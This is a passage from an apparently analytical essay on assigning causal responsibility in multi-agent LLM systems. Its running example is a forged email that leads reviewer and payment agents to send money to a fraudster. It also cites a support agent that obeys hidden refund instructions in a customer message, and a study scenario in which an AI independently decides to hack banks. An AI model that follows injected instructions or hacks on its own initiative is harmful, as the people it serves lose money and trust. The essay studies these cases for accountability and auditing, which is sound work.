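| e, a and p | Shapley value | – | – | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
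| e and d | responsibility | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| e and d | Shapley value | – | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | – |

Making the email a candidate cuts the intake agent's Shapley value from 0.42 to 0.30, because the shares still have to add up to 1. The agent did the same thing in both cases. Its degree of responsibility stays at 1, so that score is less open to dispute over how many other candidates there were.

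But the last choice in the table can distort both measures. If d's approval counts as background, investigators cannot remove it, so c makes no difference under any contingency. A supplier that persuaded the investigator to treat "the change already had another approval" as background would clear c completely, and could then make the same argument for d. Investigators should therefore decide what counts as background before calculating anything, give their reasons, and classify either all or none of a set of interchangeable components as background.

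### When each of several inputs was enough

The two approvals are a case of *over-determination*, in which several inputs were each enough to produce the result. This is common when several people or agents bring about a result together. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes it as a difficult problem for theories that define causes by what would have happened without them.

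Halpern revised his definition in 2015. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) explains that a contingency may now hold other things only at the values they actually had. Reviewer c would be decisive only if d had refused, but d approved, so c alone is not a cause. Neither is d alone, for the same reason. Changing both decisions prevents the transfer, and changing just one doesn't, so the pair is a cause.

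This seems closer to common sense than blaming neither reviewer or blaming each separately, but it leaves open how to score them. Sardianos and colleagues argue that 1/(1 + k) no longer applies, because k counts things set to values they didn't have, which the revised definition doesn't allow. Du and Chen use another formula, 1/(|X| + |W|), where X is the set of inputs that make up the cause and W is the set of things held at their actual values. For the reviewers, X has two members and W has none, so each reviewer gets 1/2 again.

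Du and Chen also prove that their test agrees with one from tort law, as long as adding an input can never prevent the outcome. Some language model steps break this condition, as the agent that packed the wrong number of bags did. Under the legal test, something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. In the payment example, c was a cause because p, a, e and c were sufficient together, but p, a and e alone were not. That set of four is one term of the polynomial, so an investigator who has the polynomial already has the sets that a lawyer would look for.

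The order of events matters too. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Halpern's definition makes Suzy the cause but not Billy. It holds fixed the fact that Billy's stone never hit the bottle, so the bottle would have survived if Suzy hadn't thrown. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) rejects holding that fact fixed, because nobody chose whether Billy's stone would hit, and treats the two as equally responsible.

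The provenance graph can at least show which situation the investigator is in. The payment step has a "used" edge to each approval, so the reviewers are in the same position. If the payment agent had paid as soon as c approved, before it could read d's approval, there would be no edge from the payment step to d's approval. Under Halpern's definition, c would then be the cause on its own. Under the game-theoretic account, d would still share responsibility because d made the same choice. I expect a court would care about both facts, but the polynomial shows neither.

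Over-determination also makes it possible to dilute blame. Suppose the reviewers' supplier had sold the company five copies instead of two, and all five had approved. Each copy's degree of responsibility would fall from 1/2 to 1/5. With e as background, the copies' combined Shapley value would fall from 1/6 to 1/21, compared with 1/3 for a single reviewer. Grouping the copies by supplier prevents this, but only if the investigator knows who built them.

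*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) treats the difficulty as a matter of how an organisation makes decisions. In its example, three factories each choose a lake to dump a pollutant in. If they choose at the same time, the fish can die without any factory being individually responsible, which is called a *responsibility gap*. If they choose in turn, some sequences of choices leave exactly one factory responsible, but others still end in a gap. Taking turns wouldn't have helped the company in the payment case, because d could still have approved the transfer after c refused. Requiring both approvals would have closed the gap, because either reviewer could then have stopped the transfer.

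### A single number for redundancy

Sardianos and colleagues want to make over-determination show up as a finding in itself. Let v(S) be how much the probability of the harm falls when the investigator suppresses every agent in the set S. Estimating it means re-running the agents, but in the worked case the values are simply 0 or 1. For a set of agents A, the *synergy residual* is

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({i})) / v(A), summing over every agent i in A

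For the two reviewers alone, suppressing both prevents the transfer but suppressing only one has no effect, so ρ = (1 − 0 − 0)/1 = 1. Sardianos and colleagues take this value, the highest possible, to mean that the combination produced the harm. An attempt at attribution laundering would therefore raise ρ instead of making the responsibility disappear.

For all four agents, however, suppressing either a or p is enough to prevent the transfer, so ρ = (1 − 1 − 1 − 0 − 0)/1 = −1. Sardianos and colleagues associate values of 0 or less with a chain in which each agent could have averted the harm alone. Anyone who saw only the −1 would have no reason to suspect that two of the four agents were redundant. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves on structures that mix sequential and parallel steps. The payment example suggests that this is a serious gap,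 because most real workflows have both.

Their own mathematics suggests a solution. They point out that ρ · v(A) equals the sum, over all agents, of the Shapley value minus the individual effect. This difference is 5/12 − 1 = −7/12 each for a and p, and 1/12 − 0 = 1/12 each for c and d. The total is −1, but the two positive differences still identify the reviewers. An investigator could report these separately, or calculate ρ for each bracket of the polynomial that contains a plus sign.

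Even a correctly calculated ρ of 1 does not measure intent. Engineers add redundant components so that a system keeps working when one fails, and Sardianos and colleagues accept that this redundancy looks the same as laundering.

### The monitor that did nothing

The polynomial leaves out the fraud monitor, m, but there are two ways to bring it in.

Meliou and colleagues define *Why-No* causality for an answer that is missing. The investigator lists things that might have existed but didn't, and tests whether adding them would have produced the answer. If adding one item is enough, its degree of responsibility is 1. If k others have to be added first, its degree is 1/(1 + k). Suppose there was no alarm, and both a copy of the payment in the monitor's queue and a rule about new bank details were missing. If the alarm needed both, each absence has a responsibility of 1/2. If either would have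 been enough, each has a responsibility of 1. This reverses the pattern for things that did happen, where alternative causes share responsibility and jointly required causes each have a responsibility of 1. Why-No responsibility is also easier to compute, and always takes polynomial time for the queries that Meliou and colleagues study.

The other way is to put the silence into the expression for the transfer. Grädel and Tannen, whose definition of a semiring appeared earlier, extend provenance to negative facts by giving each fact two variables, one for its being true and one for its being false. If m means that the monitor raised an alarm and m̄ that it didn't, the rule m · m̄ = 0 excludes any derivation that depends on both. Assuming that an alarm would have stopped the payment, the transfer becomes

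p · a · e · m̄ · (c + d)

The silence is now a but-for cause with a degree of responsibility of 1. With e as background, the Shapley values are 0.30 each for a, p and m̄, and 0.05 each for c and d. Du and Chen score omissions similarly, using a variable for the absence.

Including m̄ in the expression assumes that an alarm would have stopped the payment. If alarms go to an inbox that somebody reads the next morning, m̄ doesn't belong there, because the money would have gone anyway. The trace can't show whether the assumption holds, because it records no alarm during this payment.

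It is also hard to know when to stop adding possible causes. The company could have phoned the contractor, delayed the first payment to any new account, or bought a second monitor. Suppose the intake supplier's lawyer lists ten missing safeguards, each of which would have prevented the transfer. With e as background, the intake agent's Shapley value falls from 0.42 to 0.08. Its degree of responsibility stays at 1, but each of the ten missing safeguards also has a degree of 1. Meliou and colleagues leave generating the list to other researchers. This is a technical problem for a database, but for an organisation it depends on which safeguards somebody had a *duty* to provide, which can't be worked out with algebra.

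### Agents that react to each other, and to chance

All these calculations assume that the investigator can change each input without affecting the others. But agents often choose what to do after seeing what others have done. Triantafyllou and colleagues discuss a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin sees this and poisons the coffee, and the victim survives. Halpern's revised definition makes the bodyguard's action a cause of the survival, because the victim would have died if the coffee had contained the poison but not the antidote. However, the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without the antidote.

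Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for the information each agent acted on. They compared it with existing definitions in simulations of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid cards to win prizes. In a version with 12 actions per game, Halpern's definition violated their condition about the agents' reasons for at least 2 actions in most games, and the but-for test violated it for at least 3. Correcting for this and for causes that were not minimal changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 per cent in total, depending on the scoring method. Triantafyllou and colleagues wrote the conditions themselves, so the figures don't show that their answers are right, but they do show that the choice of definition can greatly change how much responsibility agents are assigned.

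They also design their scores so that an agent can't reduce its responsibility by increasing the number of its actions that would have to change. This would stop one reviewer from diluting its blame across several approvals, but it wouldn't stop a supplier from spreading the approvals across several copies of the reviewer, if each copy counts as an agent.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), an earlier paper from the same line of research, considered blame for a group's overall performance rather than for a single event. It compared several methods and concluded that "there is no single best choice", because the properties people want from a method conflict.

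Chance adds another complication. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, give an example in which two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction. If it brakes, car 1 has a 0.8 chance of stopping and car 2 has a 0.4 chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. To apply the Shapley value, Mu and Najib let v(S) be the probability of a crash when the cars in S behave as they did and the others do their best to avoid one:

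- Neither car brakes: 1
- Only car 2 brakes: 0.6
- Only car 1 brakes: 0.2
- Both cars brake: 0.2 · 0.6 = 0.12

Car 1's value is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. Car 2's is the average of 0.2 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.24. They add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 0.12 chance of a crash whatever the cars did. This is an improvement on measures that share out the whole of a harm even when it might have happened anyway.

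Car 1 gets more of the responsibility because it was better able to stop. That is fair if car 2 was just unlucky with the ice. But if car 2 slid because its owner never replaced the tyres, the neglect reduces its share of the responsibility. A supplier's share would also fall if its reviewer was so poor at spotting forgeries that it could hardly have prevented the transfer. The formula works for judging the agents' choices on the day, but the supplier's mistake came earlier. Mu and Najib say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

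### How people assign responsibility

When the measures disagree, asking people may not settle which one to use. *Responsibility in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making* (Saxena, Triantafyllou and Radanović, 2026) compares several formal methods based on actual causation with human judgments from a large survey. Participants judged how responsible players were for an outcome in a modified version of Goofspiel. None of the methods consistently matched their judgments, which varied with how much information the players had when they made their decisions and showed biases about particular players.

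Bias about a particular player is a good reason to use a formula instead of a person's impression, but sensitivity to information is probably a reason to distrust the formula. Most people would think it matters whether a reviewer could have known that the email was forged. A degree of responsibility calculated from pae(c + d) is the same whether c's context contained a warning about the contractor's email or nothing suspicious.

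People also care about who carried out the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a human tells an AI to make money, and the AI independently decides to hack banks. In other versions, the roles are reversed. Participants attributed more causality, blame and foreseeability to whichever one did the hacking.

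If people judge the payment in the same way, they may single out the payment agent because it sent the money, although every measure here gives it the same score as the intake agent. It isn't clear that people would be right to treat the two differently. The intake agent read a forged email and had a chance to question it, while the payment agent received an approved change and followed the company's rules.

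## Checking a causal claim by re-running the agents

Every score in the payment case depends on a claim about something that never happened. Reviewer c gets 1/2 because the company would supposedly have kept its money if both reviewers had refused, but nobody saw them refuse. The direct way to check such a claim is to run the agents again with something changed. This takes a lot of work and a well-kept record, so people often first give the transcript to a language model and ask who made the mistake.

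### Asking a model to name the culprit

Researchers call a model that does this job a *judge*. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests judges on 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which human experts marked the agent and the step that caused the failure. In the original tests, the best method for finding agents identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of runs, and the best method for finding steps identified the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

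Judges have improved a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called EMFA, in which a model works out which steps used which information, traces the error back from the final answer, and chooses between at most four candidates. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked newer models to attribute the failure. The first three rows below come from the EMFA paper and the rest from Zheng and colleagues. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

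| Method | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| guessing at random | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| a 2025 prompt containing the whole transcript | 59.5 | 15.9 | 48.3 | 5.2 |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
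| Claude Opus 5, asked directly | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The differences between the newest models mean little. Zheng and colleagues' scores on the long runs differ by multiples of about 3.6 points, which suggests they tested only 28 of them. Even the best judge picks the wrong step about half the time on short runs and more often on long ones. This accuracy is good enough to help an operator decide what to look at first, but not to justify accusing a supplier.

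In EMFA's last stage, called counterfactual verification, a model reads the log and predicts whether repairing a step would have made the run succeed, without re-running the agents. The experts who labelled Who&When also relied on judgment. A perfect score would therefore show that the model agrees with the experts about what would have happened, but the experts could be wrong.

### Labels from injected errors

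*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) creates labelled failures by re-running agents. It starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step, and adds an instruction that makes the agent commit an error there. The agents then carry on. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, *Who&When Pro* keeps a run only if the error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failed runs, each labelled with the step and type of the error and, in multi-agent systems, the agent that made it.

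These labels have a much better causal basis than an expert's opinion, but they aren't quite proof, because an agent that succeeded once may fail on a second attempt for unrelated reasons. There may also be far fewer than 12,326 independent cases. *CatchBench* (2026) excludes the benchmark from its own tests, partly because the released data don't identify which runs share a starting point.

More seriously, injected errors can be too easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of the runs, in which an agent called ALFAgent plays a text game about household chores. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8 per cent of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2 per cent and o3 in 56.3 per cent. A simple classifier that looked at the words of one step at a time found it in all 311, even though it could not detect contradictions between steps, such as an agent declaring a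 book ready to put away after an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. The classifier also found the faulty step in 95.2 per cent of 3,276 runs from a second agent system.

ALFAgent's runs contain another clue to the injected error. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops right after the error because of how the researchers resumed the run. Xu and Gao trained two small models on the benchmark's labels, and both scored at least 99.7 per cent. When they then filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 points, while the untrained judges lost at most 9. A supplier offering a judge with a near-perfect score should therefore have to show how it performs on failures that occurred without being injected.

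Results on another benchmark, AFTraj, show how much this can matter. It contains both kinds of failure, and a word-based classifier found 65.7 per cent of the injected errors but only 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 per cent. The two tied overall, at 50.3 per cent, only because of the proportion of injected errors in the test. (Most of the natural failures also came from a different type of task, so the planting may not explain the whole gap.)

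Each run in Who&When Pro contains a single injected error, so it also doesn't deliberately include cases like the two reviewers. Nobody has shown that a judge that does well on it could recognise two errors when either alone was enough to cause the failure.

### When experts disagree

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that this is often false. Three experts hired for its benchmark, MP-Bench, read the same 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2 per cent, two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked 56.1 per cent. In one example, an analyst expects the agents to search the web first and blames the step that started with code, while another thinks starting with code is fine.

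In and colleagues therefore ask each model three times and rank the steps by how often it picks them. They compare this ranking with the experts' ranking, using a score that reaches 1 for a perfect match and gives the most weight to the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier low scores came from the design of the benchmarks rather than from the models' lack of ability.

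The low early scores seem to reflect both ambiguity in the runs and a lack of ability in the models. *DeFA* (2026) reports that even some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, so a strict score will mark some reasonable answers wrong. But newer models have roughly tripled the step score on the short Who&When runs without any change to the design, so a lack of ability must explain a good part of the early results. Disagreement between experts also doesn't show that they are all right, since an expert who marks a step that the others don't may have noticed something subtle or made a mistake.

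Re-running the agents can settle part of such a disagreement. An investigator can make the agent search the web first and see whether it gets the right answer. Re-runs can't show whether it *should* have searched first, because that depends on what people were entitled to expect from it.

Who&When uses the usual definition of the culprit, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. This is a problem in the payment case too, because the definition identifies the intake agent's extraction of the bank details and can never identify either reviewer's approval. Correcting one approval leaves the other in place, so the run would still fail.

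### How Causal Agent Replay works

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents open-source software that tests steps by re-running them. It treats the run as a *causal model*, meaning a set of variables with a rule for how each one arises from earlier ones. Each step k has three variables:

- the state s_k, which is everything the model receives, including its instructions, the tool descriptions and the messages so far
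- the action a_k, which the model picks at random according to its own probabilities for that state
- the observation o_k, which is the result that the tool returns

The run ends with an outcome y between 0 and 1. The user decides how to score it, for example as 1 if the fraudster got the money and 0 if not.

An investigator can intervene on a step in five ways:

| Operation | What it does | Example from the payment case |
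|---|---|---|
| do_resample | has the agent decide again from the same state | ask reviewer c again |
| do_action | forces a particular action | make c refuse |
| do_observation | replaces a tool's result | return the contractor's old bank details |
| do_context | edits the history | delete the forged email |
| do_policy | swaps the model from that step onwards | give c's job to another model |

After any of these, the agents make all later decisions again. They act partly at random, so a single re-run is weak evidence. The software therefore repeats the re-run and reports the proportion of bad outcomes with a confidence interval.

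Shah bases attribution on do_resample. To test step k, the software keeps the recorded actions before it, has the agent decide again, and lets the run continue to the end. It repeats this process K times. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, step k looks important.

The complication is that re-running a step also re-runs everything after it. Take Shah's example of a support agent that reads a customer's message containing hidden instructions to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on a refund and then issues it. Suppose that it decides on a refund 60 per cent of the time and that the look-up has no bearing on this. These figures are made up:

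| Step that the agent repeats | Refunds afterwards | Drop from the recorded run |
|---|---|---|
| looking up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| deciding on a refund | 60% | 40 points |
| issuing the refund | 100% | 0 points |

The look-up seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because repeating it gives the agent another chance to decide. Shah's solution is the *point of commitment*, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Deciding again after that point no longer rescues the run. In this example, the method correctly identifies the decision as the point of commitment.

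### What resampling can miss

The rule gives a strange result for the two reviewers. Suppose c ran before d, and each would independently approve the forgery half the time if asked again. Repeating c's review also repeats d's, so both refuse in 25 per cent of the re-runs and the transfer goes through in 75 per cent. Repeating only d's review changes nothing, because c has already approved. The point of commitment is therefore c, but it would have been d if d had run first. The rule correctly shows when the company lost its last chance to stop the payment, but this is a poor reason to blame one copy of the reviewer and clear the other.

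The answer can also depend on how many re-runs the investigator does. If repeating a step rescues the run 5 per cent of the time, there is about a 36 per cent chance that none of 20 re-runs will rescue it. The software would then put the point of commitment too early.

Perhaps the most important gap in resampling is that it misses agents that are reliably bad. If c approves every change it sees, asking it again always produces another approval, so resampling finds no effect. Resampling shows whether c might have decided differently. To find out whether a different decision would have mattered, an investigator should also use do_action to make c refuse. Because either reviewer's approval was enough, the investigator also has to make both refuse together.

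### Shapley values from re-runs

To handle steps that interact, Shah estimates Shapley values by holding steps at their recorded actions one by one, in different orders, while the agent decides the remaining steps again. If S is the set of steps held in place, v(S) is the proportion of re-runs that end badly.

Shah tested this on an artificial three-step model with a known answer. The outcome is bad only if the first two steps both go wrong, and the third step is irrelevant. The published total of 0.91 corresponds to each of the first two steps going wrong 30 per cent of the time when repeated:

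- With neither step held, the outcome is bad with probability 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09.
- With one held, the probability is 0.3.
- With both held, it is 1.

A step that joins first adds 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, and a step that joins second adds 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. Each step averages 0.455, for a total of 0.91. The remaining 0.09 is the chance that things would have gone wrong anyway. Shah's software estimated 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909.

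Testing one step at a time would have counted the same harm more than once. Repeating the first step, which also repeats the second, gives a drop of 0.91, and repeating the second alone gives a drop of 0.70, for a total of 1.61.

The arithmetic works, but the test provides little evidence about real agents. It uses a tiny model that Shah designed, and Shah's demonstration on a support agent has no independently established answer to check the result against. Also, if the software holds "issue the refund" at its recorded action, the refund happens whatever the agent decided before. The step that carries out the decision would then get as much credit as the decision itself, although Shah warns against blaming that step. Investigators could avoid this by treating a decision and its automatic consequences as one step.

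Shah acknowledges several other limits. If a language model scores the outcomes, its errors add noise, so a fixed rule is better. Tools with real effects are out of scope, and the demonstrations use imitations. The payment case needs an imitation bank, because otherwise the software would send the fraudster another 40,000 dollars each time it tested a step. But the result depends on whether the imitation bank behaves like the real one.

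### Correcting a step instead of repeating it

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a model write three small corrections to a step, then checks whether any of them turns the failure into a success. If one does, the step gets a causal responsibility score of 1, and otherwise 0. This can catch a mistake that the agent would make every time, which resampling (asking the agent to try again) can't.

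CausalFlow found a working repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 per cent, but it re-ran the work on only one of its four benchmarks. That benchmark, a set of Python programming problems, accounts for 201 of the repairs. (Its published counts are inconsistent, with 523 passes and 488 failures out of 947 problems.) On the other three, a model predicted what would have happened after the correction, so the remaining 354 repairs depend on the kind of judgment that re-running was supposed to replace.

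A successful repair doesn't show that the original step was at fault. An edit to the last step could fix almost any failed run by supplying the right answer. CausalFlow prefers small edits partly for this reason, but a small edit can still contain the whole answer. Trying more corrections also gives every step more chances to score 1.

### Restoring the moment before the decision

All these tests assume that the investigator can restore the system to its state before the step. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) shows how this restoration can fail without anyone noticing.

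The researchers saved snapshots of a test environment at 24 points and checked each restored copy with a *hash*, a short code that changes if the data it is computed from changes. The check caught all 45 alterations they deliberately made to the saved fields. They then continued each run with a fixed script instead of a language model, so that the agent could not introduce variation. The environment's tools failed at random in 5 or 20 per cent of calls.

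Copies can agree with one another without reproducing the original run. For each of the 24 points, five copies with identical hashes behaved identically, but they differed from the original run at 9 points with the lower failure rate and at 20 with the higher one.

The cause was the random number generator, which produces a long sequence fixed by a starting value called a *seed*. The original run had already used part of the sequence by the time of the snapshot. The copies had the right seed but started from a different place, so different tool calls failed. The copies agreed with each other because they all started from the same wrong place. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the sequence, every copy matched the original run. Rebuilding the state by replaying all the earlier steps also worked.

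The final result was the same in every case because the script retried failed calls. Anyone who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't test whether such differences change what a language model does, but the differences plausibly could. For example, the payment agent might stop and ask a person for help if its first call to the bank fails.

### The replay certificate

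Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who makes a causal claim from a replay to report a *replay certificate*, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a reference run when neither has been edited. The reference can be the original continuation or one rebuilt by replaying the earlier steps. The experiment shows that comparing restored copies only with one another isn't enough.

The certificate an investigator needs depends on the claim. To claim that this exact sequence of events would have ended differently, the investigator needs restored runs that match the reference step for step. A claim that the agent would have approved less often requires only that restored and original runs produce similar approval rates, within a margin set in advance. The investigator should also show that the check would have detected a difference if there had been one.

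Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such certificate in the earlier work they examined, including Who&When Pro, Causal Agent Replay and CausalFlow. Shah's software is designed to report how often a replayed action matches the recorded one, but the paper gives no figure.

The second type of certificate is hard to apply to a real incident, because the fraud happened once and a rate can't be measured from a single run. The company would have to measure agreement on test runs of the same system, preferably before anything went wrong.

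Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe four ways to edit what an agent sees while leaving the rest of the system alone:

| Edit | Example from the payment case |
|---|---|
| repair the error in place | put the contractor's real account number in the email |
| attribute the same words to another source | present the email's text as a message from the finance director |
| substitute harmless text of the same length | replace the email with a routine one |
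| insert an error where there was none | add the forged email to a run that went well |

Replacing the email with harmless text is a useful control because deleting it also shortens the context, which might change c's behaviour regardless of what the email said. Changing the apparent source of a text can also have a large effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented models with identical wrong claims, either as their own earlier thoughts or as text from elsewhere. The models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims seemed to come from elsewhere.

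Editing the history doesn't undo changes an error has already made elsewhere. If the intake agent had saved the fraudster's account number in the company's supplier list, deleting the email from c's context would leave the number in the list. The re-run would then measure only the effect of c *seeing* the email. To measure the email's whole effect, the investigator has to re-run from before it arrived, or also remove the number from the list.

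### Hosted models

Most companies use models that run on a provider's computers, and these models may not give the same answer twice. A model's *temperature* setting controls how randomly it picks each token, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one. Shah explains that answers can vary even at 0, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many other requests the provider is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change as well. Some of the newest models don't let users set a temperature.

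Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, at a temperature of 1. None of the four repeated calls reproduced the earlier answer, whereas all 34 calls matched exactly on a server they controlled. Four calls are very few, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed. The episodes also diverged quickly, and 52 of 56 repeated calls no longer followed the original path, which left little to compare.

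With a hosted model, an investigator can usually support a claim about how often something happens, but not about exactly what would have happened on the day. If the company lost the money in 19 of 20 re-runs with the email and in none of 20 without it, that would still be strong evidence, provided the model was the same as on the day.

### What to store, and what to say without a replay

Some research benchmarks come with everything needed for a re-run, such as TraceElephant, which *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduces with full traces and reproducible environments. A company has to arrange this before an incident. For each step, it needs to keep:

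- the exact text that the model received, including instructions and tool descriptions
- the model's exact version and settings, and the seed if there is one
- the model's full output, so that the earlier steps can be replayed without calling it again
- every tool result, and the files and databases as they were at that moment
- the position in each random sequence, the time on the system's clock, and anything else held in the program's memory that could affect the next step
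- the version of the ordinary code, including the approval rule
- a safe imitation of each tool that has real effects
- the agreement rate from rehearsals in which nobody changed anything

Payments need one more precaution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes the gap between an action taking effect in the outside world and the software recording it. If the program crashes in between, the log won't show that the action happened. Jarmak's remedy is to save the intended action with its own identifier before the agent acts. A restarted agent can then use the identifier to avoid sending the money twice, and an investigator can use it to look up the transfer at the bank.

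Resampling requires the model that made the original decision, so even a perfect record may not be enough if the provider has withdrawn that model or changed it under the same name. Running the newest version instead amounts to do_policy, since it replaces the agent under investigation. If the new model always refuses the forgery, that doesn't show that the old one would ever have refused it.

Some claims survive without the old model:

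| Claim | What can still support it |
|---|---|
| The account number in the payment came from the email. | the trace, by matching the text |
| The payment software would have accepted either approval alone. | running that software again with one approval removed |
| c tended to approve forgeries like this one. | old logs of c's decisions in similar cases |
| A competent reviewer could have spotted the forgery. | giving the same context to people or other models |
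| c would have refused if the email had contained a different sentence. | nothing, unless somebody tested it while the model was available |

The claim about the payment software can be exact because no model has to decide anything. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) uses this kind of replay to find decisive steps on a benchmark that scores each run by the final state of a database. It replays recorded actions with a change, without calling a model again. This works for approvals and transfers but is less helpful for the silent fraud monitor, which left no action to change.

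The claim about a competent reviewer is relevant to whether c was good enough for the job, but it doesn't show what c itself would have done. To find that out, the company needs the original model, and the supplier that built the reviewers may control how long that model stays available. As soon as the company discovers the loss, it should ask the supplier to preserve the model.

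## Choosing the level of detail and paying for it

A company has to decide how much its agents' records will contain before it knows what will go wrong. The main choice is the record's *granularity*, the size of the smallest unit it distinguishes. A finer record lets people answer more questions, but takes up more space and holds more private text.

### From organisations down to tokens

The table shows what records of increasing detail could establish about the fictional payment fraud.

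| Smallest unit | What the record could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| organisation | one supplier's software approved the change and another's sent the money | whether one reviewer approved or both |
| agent | c and d both approved, and p paid | what c and d relied on |
| step | both reviews used the bank details that the intake agent extracted from the email | where each value in the payment came from |
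| tool argument | the account number came from the email | why c approved |
| passage of context | which passages c received, so that somebody can test them one by one | which words in a passage mattered |
| token | which words most affected the probability that c would approve | whether c should have refused |

If the company recorded only the agents' names, nobody could tell that both reviewers had relied on the same forged email. The record would look the same if c had read the email and d had phoned the contractor. The difference matters because a second reviewer adds little protection when both believe the same forgery. A record of steps distinguishes the two cases, since it shows both reviews using the same bank details.

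An investigator can usually turn a detailed record into a coarser one, for example by grouping all of c's steps together, but can't recover the detail from a coarse record. Grouping by organisation is an exception, because it requires the company to keep a separate list of who built and who runs each agent.

Wang and colleagues match the level of detail to its use. A record of whole runs is enough for a rough audit and a record of steps is enough for debugging, but checks on dangerous actions need individual tool arguments. Tool arguments are probably the right minimum for payments, since a fraudster only has to change one of them. The token level takes the most resources, and token scores are rarely worth storing because anybody with the exact text and access to the model's internals can calculate them later.

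### What a judge loses without the inputs

The clearest measurement of what a thinner record costs comes from TraceElephant, the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The researchers ran three agent systems on public test tasks and kept the 220 runs, out of 380, that failed:

| System | How it works | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | assembles a new team of agents for each task | 85 |
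| Magentic-One | uses a fixed team under one orchestrator | 91 |
| SWE-Agent | uses a single agent that edits code | 44 |

Software between the agents and the model saved every request and response, so nobody had to change the agents. Each trace contains everything the model received on each call, along with metadata such as the agents' prompts, tools and overall design.

Three people experienced in building such systems then used the whole trace to mark the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Before they discussed the difficult cases, they agreed less on the step (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64) than on the agent (0.72). On this measure, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

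Their rule differs from the one behind Who&When, the older benchmark of failed runs, but still allows only one culprit. They blame the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, and they excuse a mistake if a later agent had the job of catching it. In the payment case, this would clear the intake agent and blame whichever reviewer approved first, if an alarm from the monitor wouldn't have stopped the payment.

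The main judge was an agent running on GPT-4o that could look up any step in the trace and knew the correct result of the task. These are its percentages of correct answers:

| What the judge had | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| outputs only | 54 | 17 |
| outputs and metadata | 56 | 19 |
| outputs and inputs | 57 | 23 |
| the full trace | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| the full trace and re-runs | 66.7 | 33.3 |

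Removing both inputs and metadata lowers accuracy by about 12 points for identifying the agent and 13 for identifying the step. The drop in step accuracy is more serious because the judge identified few steps correctly to begin with, and it now misses more than two fifths of those. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would presumably do better on every row, but they still couldn't use inputs that weren't recorded.

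Inputs matter because a log of outputs records the order in which the agents wrote things, but not what each of them had read. Suppose the forged email contained an obvious warning sign and c approved the change anyway. Either c ignored the warning, or the intake agent had left it out of the summary c received. The outputs could look the same in both cases.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that developers couldn't reliably attribute the failure in at least 21 per cent of Who&When's 184 runs, or about 39 of them, because the logs contained only outputs. If the experts who labelled those runs had only the same logs, some of their labels were probably guesses.

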